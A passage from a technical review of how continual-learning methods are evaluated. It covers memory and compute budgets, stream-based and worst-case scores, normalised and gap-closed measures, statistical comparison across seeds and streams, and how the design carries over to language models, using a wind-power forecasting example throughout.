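Where storage really is limited, methods are hard to compare because they store different things. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, a software library with 19 methods, convert everything a method stores to megabytes. They count stored images, features, copies of earlier models, added network parts and "prompts" (small sets of learned inputs that steer a fixed network). Their worked example is iCaRL, a replay method, on small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels:

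| What iCaRL keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| 2,000 images of 3,072 bytes each | 6.14 MB |
| The current network, 472,756 weights of 4 bytes each | 1.89 MB |
| A copy of the previous network | 1.89 MB |
| Total | 9.93 MB |

A copy of this network takes up as much space as about 615 images, but that number depends on the data. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) puts an ImageNet image at 150,528 bytes, 49 times the size of one of these images, so a copy of the same network would take up only as much space as about a dozen ImageNet images. The paper also cites a proposal to correct for unequal memory by letting replay methods store more images when competing methods use more memory for other things.

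At the wind farm, Online EWC needs no stored samples, but it keeps two extra numbers for every weight, the previous value and the importance. The whole archive of wind data is 11,000 hours of eight numbers each, or 88,000 numbers. If the network has more than 44,000 weights, Online EWC takes more memory than storing the whole archive. Privacy may still be a reason to use it.

Li and colleagues then measured accuracy under a range of memory budgets. Among networks trained from scratch, replay methods became much more accurate with more memory. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL rose from about 35 per cent accuracy at 4 MB to 91 per cent at 100 MB. WA, another replay method, reached only 82 per cent with nearly as much memory. But 100 MB holds roughly 30,000 of the 50,000 training images, so at that budget iCaRL is close to joint training. EWC and LwF used little memory and had low accuracy throughout.

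Methods that start from a pretrained network did best with small memory budgets. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.6 per cent with 16 MB and CodaPrompt 83.8 per cent with 15.7 MB. On another image collection, raising RanPAC's budget from 16 to 439 MB improved its accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Excluding the pretrained network from these budgets favours the methods that use one. The image transformer behind RanPAC has about 86 million weights and takes up about 340 MB, more than twice the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. Li and colleagues exclude the network because networks of different sizes would otherwise dominate the totals, but the budgets are then comparable only between methods that start from the same network.

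One of their comparisons is also unreliable. They conclude that extra memory can be wasted, based partly on L2P, a prompt method that used over 440 MB and did worse than CodaPrompt. But their own detailed calculation for L2P gives 0.49 MB.

Holding one resource equal can also hide a difference in another. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes an add-on for existing methods that keeps the number of training epochs the same but roughly doubles the memory. Comparing it with the original method given twice the memory would show whether the gain comes from the add-on itself or from the extra memory.

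### Which layers may train

An update may change the whole network or only its last few layers. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, tested whether this choice affects which method looks best. They trained a ResNet-18 with either all eight of its blocks of layers free to change or only the last one, two, three or six. They compared five methods, including Online EWC and LwF, on five image datasets, with 11 task orders per dataset.

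For each pair of depths, they measured how well the two rankings of the methods agreed with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means exactly reversed ones. The average τ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST, so changing the depth reversed the order of about a quarter of the ten pairs formed by the five methods on the first dataset and about a tenth on the second. The rankings differed most between training only the last block and training everything.

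This doesn't show that depth alone changes the ranking. Iordache and colleagues used the same settings for each method at every depth, and acknowledge that some of the differences may come from settings that suit one depth better than another. The penalty in Online EWC, for instance, is a sum over the weights that can change, so the same strength λ gives a different total when most of the network is frozen. Chance will also reorder methods with similar accuracies. Computing τ between two runs at the same depth with different random seeds would show how much.

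The network also started from random weights, so the frozen blocks never learned anything. Practitioners usually freeze layers that are already well trained, and the rankings might be more stable in that case. Finally, the study has no naive fine-tuning baseline, so it can show that the order of the five methods changes, but not whether any of them is worth using at a given depth.

Even so, a comparison should state which layers each method may change, and naive fine-tuning should be allowed to change the same layers as the continual learner. Otherwise a method that trains only the last layers may forget less only because it can change less of the network. In one of the experiments, with LwF on Fashion MNIST, forgetting rose as more blocks became trainable. Freezing layers also reduces the compute per training step, so two methods that take the same number of steps but train different numbers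 of layers don't use the same compute.

### When equal budgets are unfair

Giving every method the same resources can disadvantage one designed for different conditions. *CLIMB* (Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort, 2026) compared methods that learn from unlabelled images, giving each a memory of 2,500 images and the same amount of compute. It measured compute as the number of images that go through the backward step of training (3.7 million on CIFAR-100).

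One rival, PCMC, didn't fit the comparison. It alternates between collecting small image patches and "sleep" phases, in which it trains for 200 epochs on everything it has stored. Its memory has no limit, and it normally starts with pretraining. Lefebvre and colleagues left out the pretraining and reported PCMC's results only as a rough guide. On ImageNet-100 with 20 tasks, PCMC reached 39.4 per cent accuracy and CLIMB 52.9, although PCMC used much more compute. CLIMB may be the better method, or PCMC may perform much worse without pretraining.

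PCMC used more memory than the other methods if memory is counted in items, but perhaps not if it is counted in pixels. It stored up to 15,000 patches of 60 by 60 pixels, six times as many items as the others. If the others stored images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, PCMC's patches had less than half as many pixels in total.

Reporting accuracy at several budgets answers much of this objection, because readers can then see where each method works well. Ghunaim and colleagues repeated their main test with memories of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 images. All the methods improved with more memory, but their ranking stayed the same. *CRAM* (2025), a study of learning from video, plots accuracy at memory budgets above and below its main one. Verwimp and colleagues found that the training budget can matter a lot, with continued training using all their changes beating an equally modified new model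 by 1.2 points on the full schedule and by 4.5 points on a schedule a quarter as long.

This approach takes more work because settings that suit one budget may not suit another, so each method needs the same tuning effort at every budget. A method that can't change its memory use can be tested at only one budget, and the other methods should be tested there too. The experimenter should also choose the budgets before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the published budgets may be those where the new method happens to win.

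At the wind farm, memory budgets of 1,000, 3,000 and all 11,000 hours would cover the useful range. With the largest budget, a replay learner has the same data as the full retrain, so missing data can't explain any remaining gap between them.

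## Which scores should be reported, and how sure can one be?

In the wind-farm experiment, only forecasts for the last 1,000 hours count towards the score. This final score measures how well a model forecasts after learning from the whole stream, while a score taken throughout the stream measures how well it forecasts as it learns. An operator needs both, because they can rank methods differently.

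### Scoring during the stream

Score-then-learn evaluation provides the second kind of score, in the form of a running average:

$$\bar{E}_t = \frac{(t-1)\,\bar{E}_{t-1} + e_t}{t}$$

where eₜ is the error at step t. At the wind farms, this would count all 10,000 forecasts of the update phase. The frozen model would forecast the same hours, and the difference between the two averages would be the gain from updating so far.

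A running average changes slowly. After 10,000 hours, a week in which the error doubles raises it by only 1.7 per cent, so it helps to report the error for each month as well. The full retrain can't serve as a reference here, since it has trained on the hours being scored. A fair reference would be a series of retrains, each scored only on the hours that come after its training data.

Lin and colleagues arrange scores over time in a matrix R, where row i is the model after period i and column j is the period used for testing. Entries to the right of the diagonal measure performance on future data, and entries to the left measure what the model has kept. The score for their streaming test is the average of the entries just right of the diagonal:

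$$\text{next-period accuracy} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} R_{i,\,i+1}$$

The three wind-farm measures use only the last row of such a matrix and the top entry of its first column, so they leave out the versions of the model that were in use during most of the update phase.

Scores from different schedules aren't comparable, because testing on the next period leaves more data for training. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the method LwF trained on 70 per cent of each period's images and was 77.8 per cent accurate on the remaining 30 per cent and 75.7 per cent accurate on the next period. When it trained on all the images, its accuracy on the next period rose to 78.8 per cent, above its earlier score on the easier same-period test.

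Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, show how much a final score can leave out. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, let each method store 2,000 images, and tested the model on held-out images after every small batch. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three of the methods, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | After the last task | Average over the stream | Worst-case accuracy |
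|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 28.2 | 36.6 | 12.5 |
| MIR | 29.4 | 33.1 | 11.6 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 42.1 | 20.3 |

MIR and SCR differ by about one point in final accuracy, but SCR is nine points better both on average over the stream and in the worst case. The averages exceed the final accuracies because the model has fewer classes to choose from early on. Some of SCR's advantage probably comes from extra computation, since it replays 118 stored images at each step and the other methods replay 10. In a version of the test with 8,000 stored images, increasing simple replay to 118 images per step raised its final accuracy from 34.9 to 43.0 per cent, which matched SCR.

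### The stability gap

The worst-case accuracy in the last column comes from De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*. They tested models after every training step, whereas most researchers test only at the end of each task. For each earlier task, they take the lowest accuracy the model has had since it finished learning that task, and average these into a *minimum accuracy*. Worst-case accuracy combines this with the accuracy on the current task k:

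$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\,A_k + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\text{minimum accuracy}$$

On 100 classes of images in 20 tasks, simple replay had a final average accuracy of 32.9 per cent and a minimum accuracy of 0.5 per cent. The network almost completely lost its earlier abilities at some point after learning them, then recovered much of them. Testing only at every thousandth step gave a minimum accuracy of 3.6 per cent. More tests tend to lower the minimum even when the model is stable, because each test contains some noise. But De Lange and colleagues used 1,000 images per task, so noise would move a score of 33 per cent by only about 1.5 points.

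Their explanation is based on gradients. When a new task begins, the model already fits its stored samples well, so they produce almost no gradient and the new samples determine the first updates. The errors on old samples then rise, their gradients grow, and the model learns them again. EWC has the same weakness because its penalty is zero at the old weights and can't resist the first step away from them.

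The drop is larger when successive tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three handwritten-digit tasks in sequence, rotating the images by a fixed angle from one task to the next. Increasing the angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final accuracy by 6.6 points and the minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent.

Whether such a drop reaches the user depends on how the system updates. In the regional-grid study by He and colleagues, the old model keeps forecasting until the new one is ready, so nobody receives forecasts from a half-trained network. The stability gap matters more when a system predicts with the weights it is training. For an operator whose model updates every few months, the bigger risk is a bad update that stays in service until the next one. The error in the worst month would reveal such an update better than a test after every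 training step.

### When the next sample is too easy

A score-then-learn test can follow every rule about timing and still mislead. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a "blind" classifier that never receives the image and predicts the most common of the last few labels. On CGLM, a stream of dated photographs of 10,788 landmarks, it repeated the previous label and was right half the time, against 0.01 per cent for random guessing. On CLOC, the stream of 39 million dated photographs in which the task is to name the place, it used the last ten labels and scored 17 per cent, against 2 per cent for guessing. The classifier does well because neighbouring photographs often share a label, probably because people upload several pictures of the same place together.

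A neural network can exploit this too. Hammoud and colleagues froze a pretrained network's features and trained only the output layer on the newest samples. This method, OverAdapt, reached 82 per cent on CGLM, more than 30 points above the best published method they tested, but its accuracy on held-out images from the whole history of the stream was only 5 per cent.

Their remedy is *near-future accuracy*. The model still trains on everything up to step t, but the test uses a sample that arrives S steps later than the next one:

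$$a_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With S = 0 this is the ordinary score on the next sample. A large S would add real drift between training and testing, so Hammoud and colleagues choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than guessing, which was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC.

Networks trained on the newest samples then lost most of their accuracy on CGLM, while networks trained on samples drawn evenly from the whole past scored about the same as before and moved ahead. Methods that remembered more of the past also adapted better, which the ordinary score had hidden.

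Accuracy on the next sample is a reasonable measure for some purposes. If a photo service receives ten pictures of the same tower in a row, guessing the tower again is useful. But the score is poor evidence that the model has learned anything lasting, so a study should report both scores, along with the blind classifier's.

In forecasting, the equivalent of the blind classifier is the rule that repeats yesterday's value. Weather stays correlated for three or four days, so a learner that updated every hour could lower its error by learning that a farm is producing less than usual this week. That correction would be useless, or harmful, once the weather changed. Scoring the model on hours about four days ahead would test whether the gain lasts. He and Sick's learners update weeks apart, so they can gain little from this effect.

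### The share of the gap closed

An error of 2.177 hundredths means little without a scale. The adaptation benefit compares it with the frozen model only, while the *share of the gap closed* uses the full retrain as well:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{E_{\text{frozen}} - E_{\text{method}}}{E_{\text{frozen}} - E_{\text{retrain}}}$$

A share of 0 means the method did no better than the frozen model, and a share of 1 means it matched the full retrain. Since neither reference is a true bound, the share can be negative or exceed 1.

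The average errors at the wind farms give Online EWC a share of (4.115 − 2.177) / (4.115 − 1.717), or 81 per cent, and naive fine-tuning a share of 16 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for each farm, with the gap in hundredths.

| Farm | Gap between frozen model and full retrain | Share closed by Online EWC (%) | Share closed by naive fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.804 | 74 | 10 |
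| 2 | 0.238 | 92 | −86 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 159 | −411 |
| 4 | 0.676 | −15 | 71 |
| 5 | 10.036 | 83 | 82 |
| 6 | 5.489 | 77 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.438 | 86 | 54 |
| 8 | 3.630 | 88 | 32 |
| 9 | 1.415 | 52 | −143 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 124 | −315 |
| From the average errors | 2.398 | 81 | 16 |

Farm 5 accounts for 42 per cent of the total gap, and farms 5, 6 and 8 together account for 80 per cent. The shares in the last row therefore mostly reflect these three farms, where the frozen model performed very poorly.

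How the share is calculated hardly matters for Online EWC. Its share is 79 per cent without farm 5, 82 per cent as the plain average of the ten shares, and 85 per cent as the median. For naive fine-tuning, even the sign depends on the calculation. Its share is 16 per cent from the average errors, −31 per cent without farm 5, −69 per cent as the average of the ten shares, and 11 per cent as the median. All four numbers are arithmetically correct, which is a good reason for a paper to print the whole table.

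The shares above 100 per cent at farms 3 and 10 mean that Online EWC beat a full retrain that fell short of the ideal, either because old data made the retrain less accurate or because its settings were poor.

Using the square roots of the average squared errors also changes the share, but only slightly here. Online EWC's share falls from 81 to 77 per cent and fine-tuning's from 16 to 14.

On the regional grid, the share is close to useless for power forecasts. The average errors of the frozen model and the full retrain differ there by only 0.023, so a change of 0.005 in a method's average error moves its share by 22 points. The shares therefore vary widely, from between 17 and 57 per cent for the four replay methods to 109 and 130 per cent for the two weight-penalty methods. When the frozen model and the full retrain are this close, it is better to report the errors themselves.

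### Older measures with a jointly trained reference

The idea of measuring a learner against joint training is older than the wind-farm work. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define *intransigence* as a model's inability to learn a new task. After task k, they train a reference model on all the data so far and compare the two on held-out data from task k:

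$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

Here a* is the reference's accuracy and a with two subscripts is the learner's. A negative value means the learner does better on the new task than the reference does, which Chaudhry and colleagues interpret as a benefit of having learned the earlier tasks.

When the tasks bring new classes, low intransigence can also result from forgetting. A network that has forgotten all the old classes chooses only among the new ones, which is an easier problem than the reference has to solve, so even naive fine-tuning can have a very low intransigence. Intransigence should therefore be reported with a forgetting score, and Chaudhry and colleagues propose the two as a pair.

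Their forgetting score subtracts the current accuracy on a task from the best accuracy the model ever had on it. In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after four successive tasks. Forgetting is 0.3 by this definition and 0.2 if measured from the accuracy just after the first task. The wind-farm ratio uses the second kind of starting point, so it would not count an improvement that the model gained later and then lost.

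Intransigence is a difference, so it can't become huge the way a ratio can when its denominator is near zero. The closest equivalent for the wind farms is a method's error minus the full retrain's, which is 0.46 hundredths for Online EWC and 2.01 for naive fine-tuning. But without the frozen model's error for comparison, a reader can't tell whether 0.46 is a lot.

The other classic approach divides the learner's accuracy by the reference's. This gives a *normalised accuracy*, which makes results on hard and easy datasets easier to compare. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) compared incremental learners with a network trained offline on all the data at once, which scored 62.1 per cent on a set of 200 bird species and 46.1 per cent on 100 classes of sounds. With that network as the reference, a learner with 31 per cent accuracy would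 get 0.50 on the birds and 0.67 on the sounds.

A weak reference inflates this measure. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) reports both the reference accuracy and the normalised accuracy for each model. On one task, EWC and an ordinary fully connected network have similar accuracies, about 0.32 and 0.30, but their normalised accuracies are 0.91 and 0.59 because the accuracies are divided by references of 0.35 and 0.50. In some of the study's cases on pictures of house numbers, the reference was no better than chance, and a small fluctuation from the starting weights was enough to push the normalised score up.

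### Ratios with a small denominator

Forgetting ratios have the same weakness, but a small denominator doesn't fully explain the ratio of about 91 that He and colleagues report for the Online EWC autoencoder. It means that the final error is 92 times the warm-up error of about 0.005, or roughly 0.46. That is more than the 0.345 that the frozen autoencoder scored on the update phase, so the loss was severe by any standard. For the power forecasts, the same method had a ratio of about 2 on a warm-up error of about 0.037, which implies a final error of roughly 0.11. The autoencoder's ratio is about 44 times the forecaster's, but its error rose only about six times as much. (These are estimates, because the warm-up errors come from held-out data and the ratios from the whole warm-up phase.)

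The simplest remedy is to print the error on the warm-up data before and after the updates, and leave the ratio to the reader. If a single number is necessary, the denominator should be something that can't shrink to almost nothing. *Temporal Memory for Resource-Constrained Agents* (2026) divides forgetting by the score of a system with no memory at all. A result of 0 then means perfect recall, 1 means total amnesia, and anything above 1 means that the system's memories are worse than none. For a forecaster, the equivalent would be

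$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{L_{\text{new}} - L_1}$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the same as in the forgetting ratio, and L_new is the error on the warm-up data of a new model trained only on the latest block.

A high forgetting ratio also doesn't imply bad forecasts. Naive fine-tuning forgot most at farm 5, with a ratio of 7.6, yet it also closed the largest share of the gap there.

### Seeds, streams and averages

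Two runs of the same method give different errors, because the starting weights and the order of the samples are random. Repeating each run with several *seeds* (the numbers that set the random choices) shows how large this effect is. He and Sick ran each setting 20 times on the artificial data, but give one figure per model for each wind farm. At farm 4, where Online EWC did 5 per cent worse than the frozen model, another seed might well have reversed the order.

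The number after a "±" sign is often the standard deviation across seeds, which describes how much single runs vary. The uncertainty of the average is smaller:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. In the results of Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues, MIR has 29.4 ± 1.9 and simple replay 28.2 ± 1.2 over five seeds. The standard error of the difference is about 1.0 if the runs are independent, so a lead of 1.2 points is no evidence that MIR is better. Simple replay combined with LwF has 30.4 ± 0.8, and its lead of 2.2 points is more than three standard errors.

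Running more seeds doesn't show whether a result holds on another stream. A hundred runs on one spring's data from one wind farm would measure precisely how a method performs on that data, but conclusions about wind farms in general require data from more farms and more seasons.

The same formula applies across streams, where the standard deviation and the standard error are easier to confuse. On the regional grid, the standard deviation of the forecast errors across the 95 series is about 0.08, and the standard error of their mean is about 0.008. The standard deviation is the relevant one for someone with a single generator, because it measures how far one series may be from the average. Neither is enough to determine whether one method beats another.

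That question requires a *paired* comparison, in which the experimenter subtracts one method's score from the other's on each stream and then averages the differences. Some wind farms are much harder to forecast than others for all the models, so subtracting within each farm removes much of that variation. At the ten farms, Online EWC's average error is 1.94 hundredths lower than the frozen model's. The standard error of this difference is 1.44 if the two sets of errors are treated as independent and 0.83 if they are paired.

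Even the paired figure depends heavily on farm 5, whose errors are several times those of most other farms. Comparing percentages instead gives every farm the same weight. Each percentage in the table is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two errors at each farm, averaging the ten logarithms, and converting the average back into a percentage. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are based on the spread across farms.

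| Comparison | Average difference in error | 95% interval | Farms where the first model was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC against the frozen model | −40% | −51% to −26% | 9 of 10 |
| Naive fine-tuning against the frozen model | +7% | −27% to +57% | 6 of 10 |
| Online EWC against the full retrain | +17% | −2% to +40% | 2 of 10 |

The ten farms are enough to show that updating with Online EWC helped, but not whether naive fine-tuning helped or hurt on average. The full retrain probably did better than Online EWC, but the interval for the difference just includes zero.

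Runs can also be paired by seed. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same ten or twenty seeds for every model, and each seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. In a three-phase test, the natural way to do this is to train one warm-up model per seed and start the frozen model, naive fine-tuning and the continual learner from copies of it.

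All these intervals assume that the streams are independent, and streams from one region seldom are. If any two of n streams have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is larger by a factor of about

$$1 + (n-1)\,\rho$$

If the errors on 95 series have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the variance of their mean is 10.4 times what it would be if they were independent. The standard error is then more than three times as large, and the 95 series are about as informative as nine independent ones. A correlation of that size is plausible for the series on the regional grid, because they share one weather forecast and one month of evaluation.

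The intervals for the wind farms have a similar limit, because they reflect differences between farms but not between seasons. An experimenter can partly address this by dividing a longer evaluation phase into blocks of a week or more and computing the paired difference in each block. The wind-farm records allow roughly nine months of evaluation data, which would give nearly 40 weekly blocks per farm, compared with six in the published test.

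## Does the design carry over to language models and agents?

The three phases have counterparts for a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining on a large body of text is the warm-up phase. Documents or tasks that arrive later form the update stream, and questions about still later facts or tasks form the evaluation phase. The frozen model is the model as its developer released it.

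The reference models are harder to interpret here than at a wind farm. Experimenters seldom know what was in the warm-up data, a frozen language model can use new information in its prompt, and few research groups can afford a full retrain.

### What the warm-up data may contain

He and Sick's networks start from random weights, so the experimenter knows every hour of data they have trained on. The developers of most language models don't release their pretraining text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, point out that without this text, the date of a page is the only way to tell whether it is new to the model. They continued the pretraining of six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end).

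The date is at best a rough guide to whether text is new. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in these collections were new, and the crawler had visited the rest before. Further training on "new" web text therefore includes a good deal of unintended replay. Five of the six models even improved on questions about events before their cutoff, which Öncel and colleagues attribute mainly to the repeated pages.

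The warm-up data may also contain the answers to the evaluation questions. This lowers the frozen model's error and can hide a real benefit of updating, whereas undertraining the frozen model exaggerates the benefit. Pretrained forecasting models have the same contamination problem. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 of them and found 401 datasets, of which only 6 per cent had not been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Lag-Llama's pretraining data, for example, include some of the electricity-transformer series that online-forecasting studies use as test streams.

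### A frozen model with the new text in its prompt

A frozen language model can use a new document as soon as someone pastes it into the prompt, whereas the frozen wind-power network receives no recent measurements. The natural baseline for any method that stores text in the weights is therefore the frozen model with that text in its prompt.

A frozen model with the whole text in its prompt is hard to beat. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested a model with 27 billion weights on finding facts in texts of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The frozen model answered 87 per cent of 100 questions correctly with the whole text in its prompt, and 40 per cent with only the last 2,000 tokens. After some of its weights were updated on the whole text, the model answered 38 per cent correctly from the last 2,000 tokens, so the update recovered none of the loss.

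When a collection is too large for the prompt, software can search it for relevant passages and add only those, which is called *retrieval*. A retrieval reference can be weak if it searches too few passages. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) compares further pretraining on Wikipedia with a frozen model that receives the five best-matching passages, but the search covers only a random sample of 200,000 passages, which may not include the one with the answer. Retrieval also uses some compute for every question, while an update uses it once, so a fair comparison reports both amounts.

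*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, 2026) tests an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools, on simulated banking requests. The agent's weights are frozen, and the reference is a frozen model that can search the bank's complete policy documents. Adding a memory of rules drawn from earlier episodes raised the agent's success rate to 1.6 times the reference's when the only feedback was success or failure, and to 2.6 times when the agent received corrections. These gains are more convincing than gains over a model with no documents, because the reference could already look up the bank's policies.

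### Eight methods under one protocol

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is the closest language-model counterpart to the wind-farm study. It applies eight methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The data arrive in K stages in a fixed order. At each stage a method may change the prompt, the weights or an external memory, within a compute budget meant to be the same for every method. After each stage, the experimenters test the model on all the stages, including later ones.

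The results fill a matrix R, in which R with subscripts i and j is the accuracy on stage j after the i-th update. Row 0 is the frozen model. Two averages summarise the matrix:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(R_{K,1} - R_{1,1}) + (R_{K,2} - R_{2,2}) + \dots + (R_{K,K-1} - R_{K-1,K-1})}{K-1}$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{(R_{1,2} - R_{0,2}) + (R_{2,3} - R_{0,3}) + \dots + (R_{K-1,K} - R_{0,K})}{K-1}$$

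Backward transfer is the change in accuracy on a stage between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the model's lead over the frozen model on a stage it hasn't trained on yet.

Backward transfer can be misleading because it doesn't involve the frozen model. Suppose a method raises accuracy on the first stage from 30 to 70 per cent and later loses the whole gain. Its change on that stage is −40 points, while a method that never learned anything has a change of 0, even though both end at 30 per cent. The whole accuracy matrix shows that the first method learned the stage and then forgot it.

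The eight methods fall into four families:

- **Prompt methods.** GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the prompt and keeps the best version. ACE maintains a list of notes.
- **Supervised training.** Plain fine-tuning (SFT) trains all the weights on the new examples. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) does too, but also pulls the model's outputs towards those of the previous stage's model.
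- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes several answers to each question. GRPO reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones.
- **Context compression.** Cartridges trains a small block of stored state that the frozen model loads before each question. In-place TTT makes temporary changes to a few layers while the model processes an input.

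The training budgets were less equal than the protocol implies. The four methods in the middle two families make one pass over 500 examples per stage, or about 16 training steps. Cartridges trains on 8,192 generated conversations per stage, and In-place TTT takes 50 steps with batches twice as large. Plain fine-tuning also uses a learning rate three to ten times lower than SDFT's because it collapsed at higher rates, so this version may have learned very little.

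### Three domains and six years of company reports

The first test has three unrelated stages, each with 500 training examples. The model learns to call software tools, then to answer numerical questions about financial reports, and then to answer multiple-choice questions in biology. Another test has six stages, one for each year from 2015 to 2020. The model reads a company's annual report and predicts whether the company's share price rose over the following 30 days.

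| Method | Three domains | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Large gain on finance, almost all lost after biology | Worse on future years |
| ACE | Similar, slightly steadier | Better on past years, not on future ones |
| Plain fine-tuning | Below the frozen model in at least one domain | Near chance |
| SDFT | At or above the frozen model in all three | Past years about 50%, future years up to 62% |
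| GRPO | Below the frozen model in at least one domain | Worse on past and future years |
| SDPO | Above on finance and biology, below on tool use | Held its accuracy on future years |
| Cartridges | Flat or falling | About 55–58% |
| In-place TTT | Flat or falling | 47% on average |

SDFT is the only method that matched or beat the frozen model on all three final scores in the first test. The result is modest because the tests are small. The tool-use test has 50 questions, so a score of 55 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. The other two tests have 128 and 68 questions.

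The study's method of choosing models adds to the doubt. After each stage, it carried forward the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that did best on the current task, and it lists no separate data for this choice. The same questions therefore appear to have been used both to select the checkpoint and to score it. As with settings chosen on the test data, this makes accuracy just after training look too high, which exaggerates both the learning and the later forgetting.

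The share-price scores are even less certain. After training on 2019, the only future year left is 2020, which has 50 reports. An accuracy of 62 per cent would mean 31 correct answers, and a rule that always predicts a rise would get the same score if 31 of the 50 shares rose. The test years were also already past when Qwen3 came out in 2025, and its pretraining text probably includes plenty about the pandemic. But the frozen model was right only about half the time, so it doesn't seem to have memorised the share prices.

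### Facts that changed and facts that didn't

A third test in the same study matches the streaming design better because its data are newer than the model. It compares Wikipedia on 20 November 2025, 1 December 2025, 1 January 2026 and 1 February 2026. Each of the three intervals provides 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 facts that stayed the same throughout are used to check whether learning the changed facts damages the model's other knowledge.

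The scores are based on F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original version of the test, the methods behaved as follows:

- GEPA had the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 in the first interval and 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. ACE showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.
- SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, and SDPO's fell by less. Neither learned the changes well.
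- GRPO beat the frozen model on changed facts by 1.6 points on average, and by 6.2 points in the second interval, without losing unchanged facts.
- Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed close to the frozen model.

Much of this pattern disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting or the order of a list, so the researchers kept only types of fact that can clearly change and used a language model to filter out cosmetic edits. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT and SDPO then no longer damaged the unchanged facts. On changed facts, plain fine-tuning and SDFT also scored about the same as the frozen model. Only SDPO and GRPO beat it in the last interval, scoring about 0.22 against 0.17.

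The frozen model scores 0.17 even though Qwen3 was published months before the first snapshot and can't have learned of these edits in pretraining. But an edit can record an older fact, and some answers are easy to guess, at least in part. An ideal test would drop the facts that the frozen model already gets right.

GEPA's lead is doubtful for a different reason. Its optimiser received its reward on the validation set, which contains changed facts, so it could tune the prompt to the test. For the other methods, the study doesn't make clear whether the 50 test facts are among the 500 training facts. If they aren't, a model has little chance of learning them, since knowing one city's new mayor doesn't help it name another's. The scores would then mostly reflect better guesses and formatting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by training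 on twenty facts one at a time and then testing the first nineteen with new questions about the same facts. How many of them the model could still use depended on the training method and on whether the examples repeated one sentence or varied it.

None of the eight methods is simple retrieval. A frozen model with the current Wikipedia article in its prompt would probably answer most of these questions, and an operator would try that first.

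The study also has no model trained on pooled data, so a flat result could mean that the method failed or that 500 examples were too few for any method. Cartridges comes closest, since it trains a new block of state at every stage on material from all the stages so far. But it leaves the model's own weights frozen, so it shows only how much a small add-on can learn from pooled data. Cartridges also has access to old data that most of the other methods lack. On Wikipedia, its first batch of articles even includes those about the unchanged facts, which makes its steady score on the probe less impressive.

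### Stand-ins for the full retrain

The most common substitute is joint fine-tuning, in which the released model trains on all the later tasks together. *MLLM-CTBench* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) did this for two models that process both images and text, using seven tasks that included mathematics, medicine and art. The table gives the average score over all seven after the last task.

| Model or method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
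|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 24.9 | 31.2 |
| Naive fine-tuning, one task after another | 35.6 | 57.7 |
| DER, a replay method | 48.1 | 62.3 |
| A separate copy fine-tuned for each task | 52.3 | 68.0 |
| Joint fine-tuning on all tasks | 50.5 | 69.1 |

On Qwen, the replay method closed 82 per cent of the gap between the frozen model and joint fine-tuning. The same calculation would be misleading on LLaVA, because the frozen model has no score for one of the mathematics tasks and the printed average counts it as zero. Its other six scores average 29.1. The seven scores for a method that freezes part of LLaVA average 47.4, not the printed 52.07, which would put that method above joint fine-tuning.

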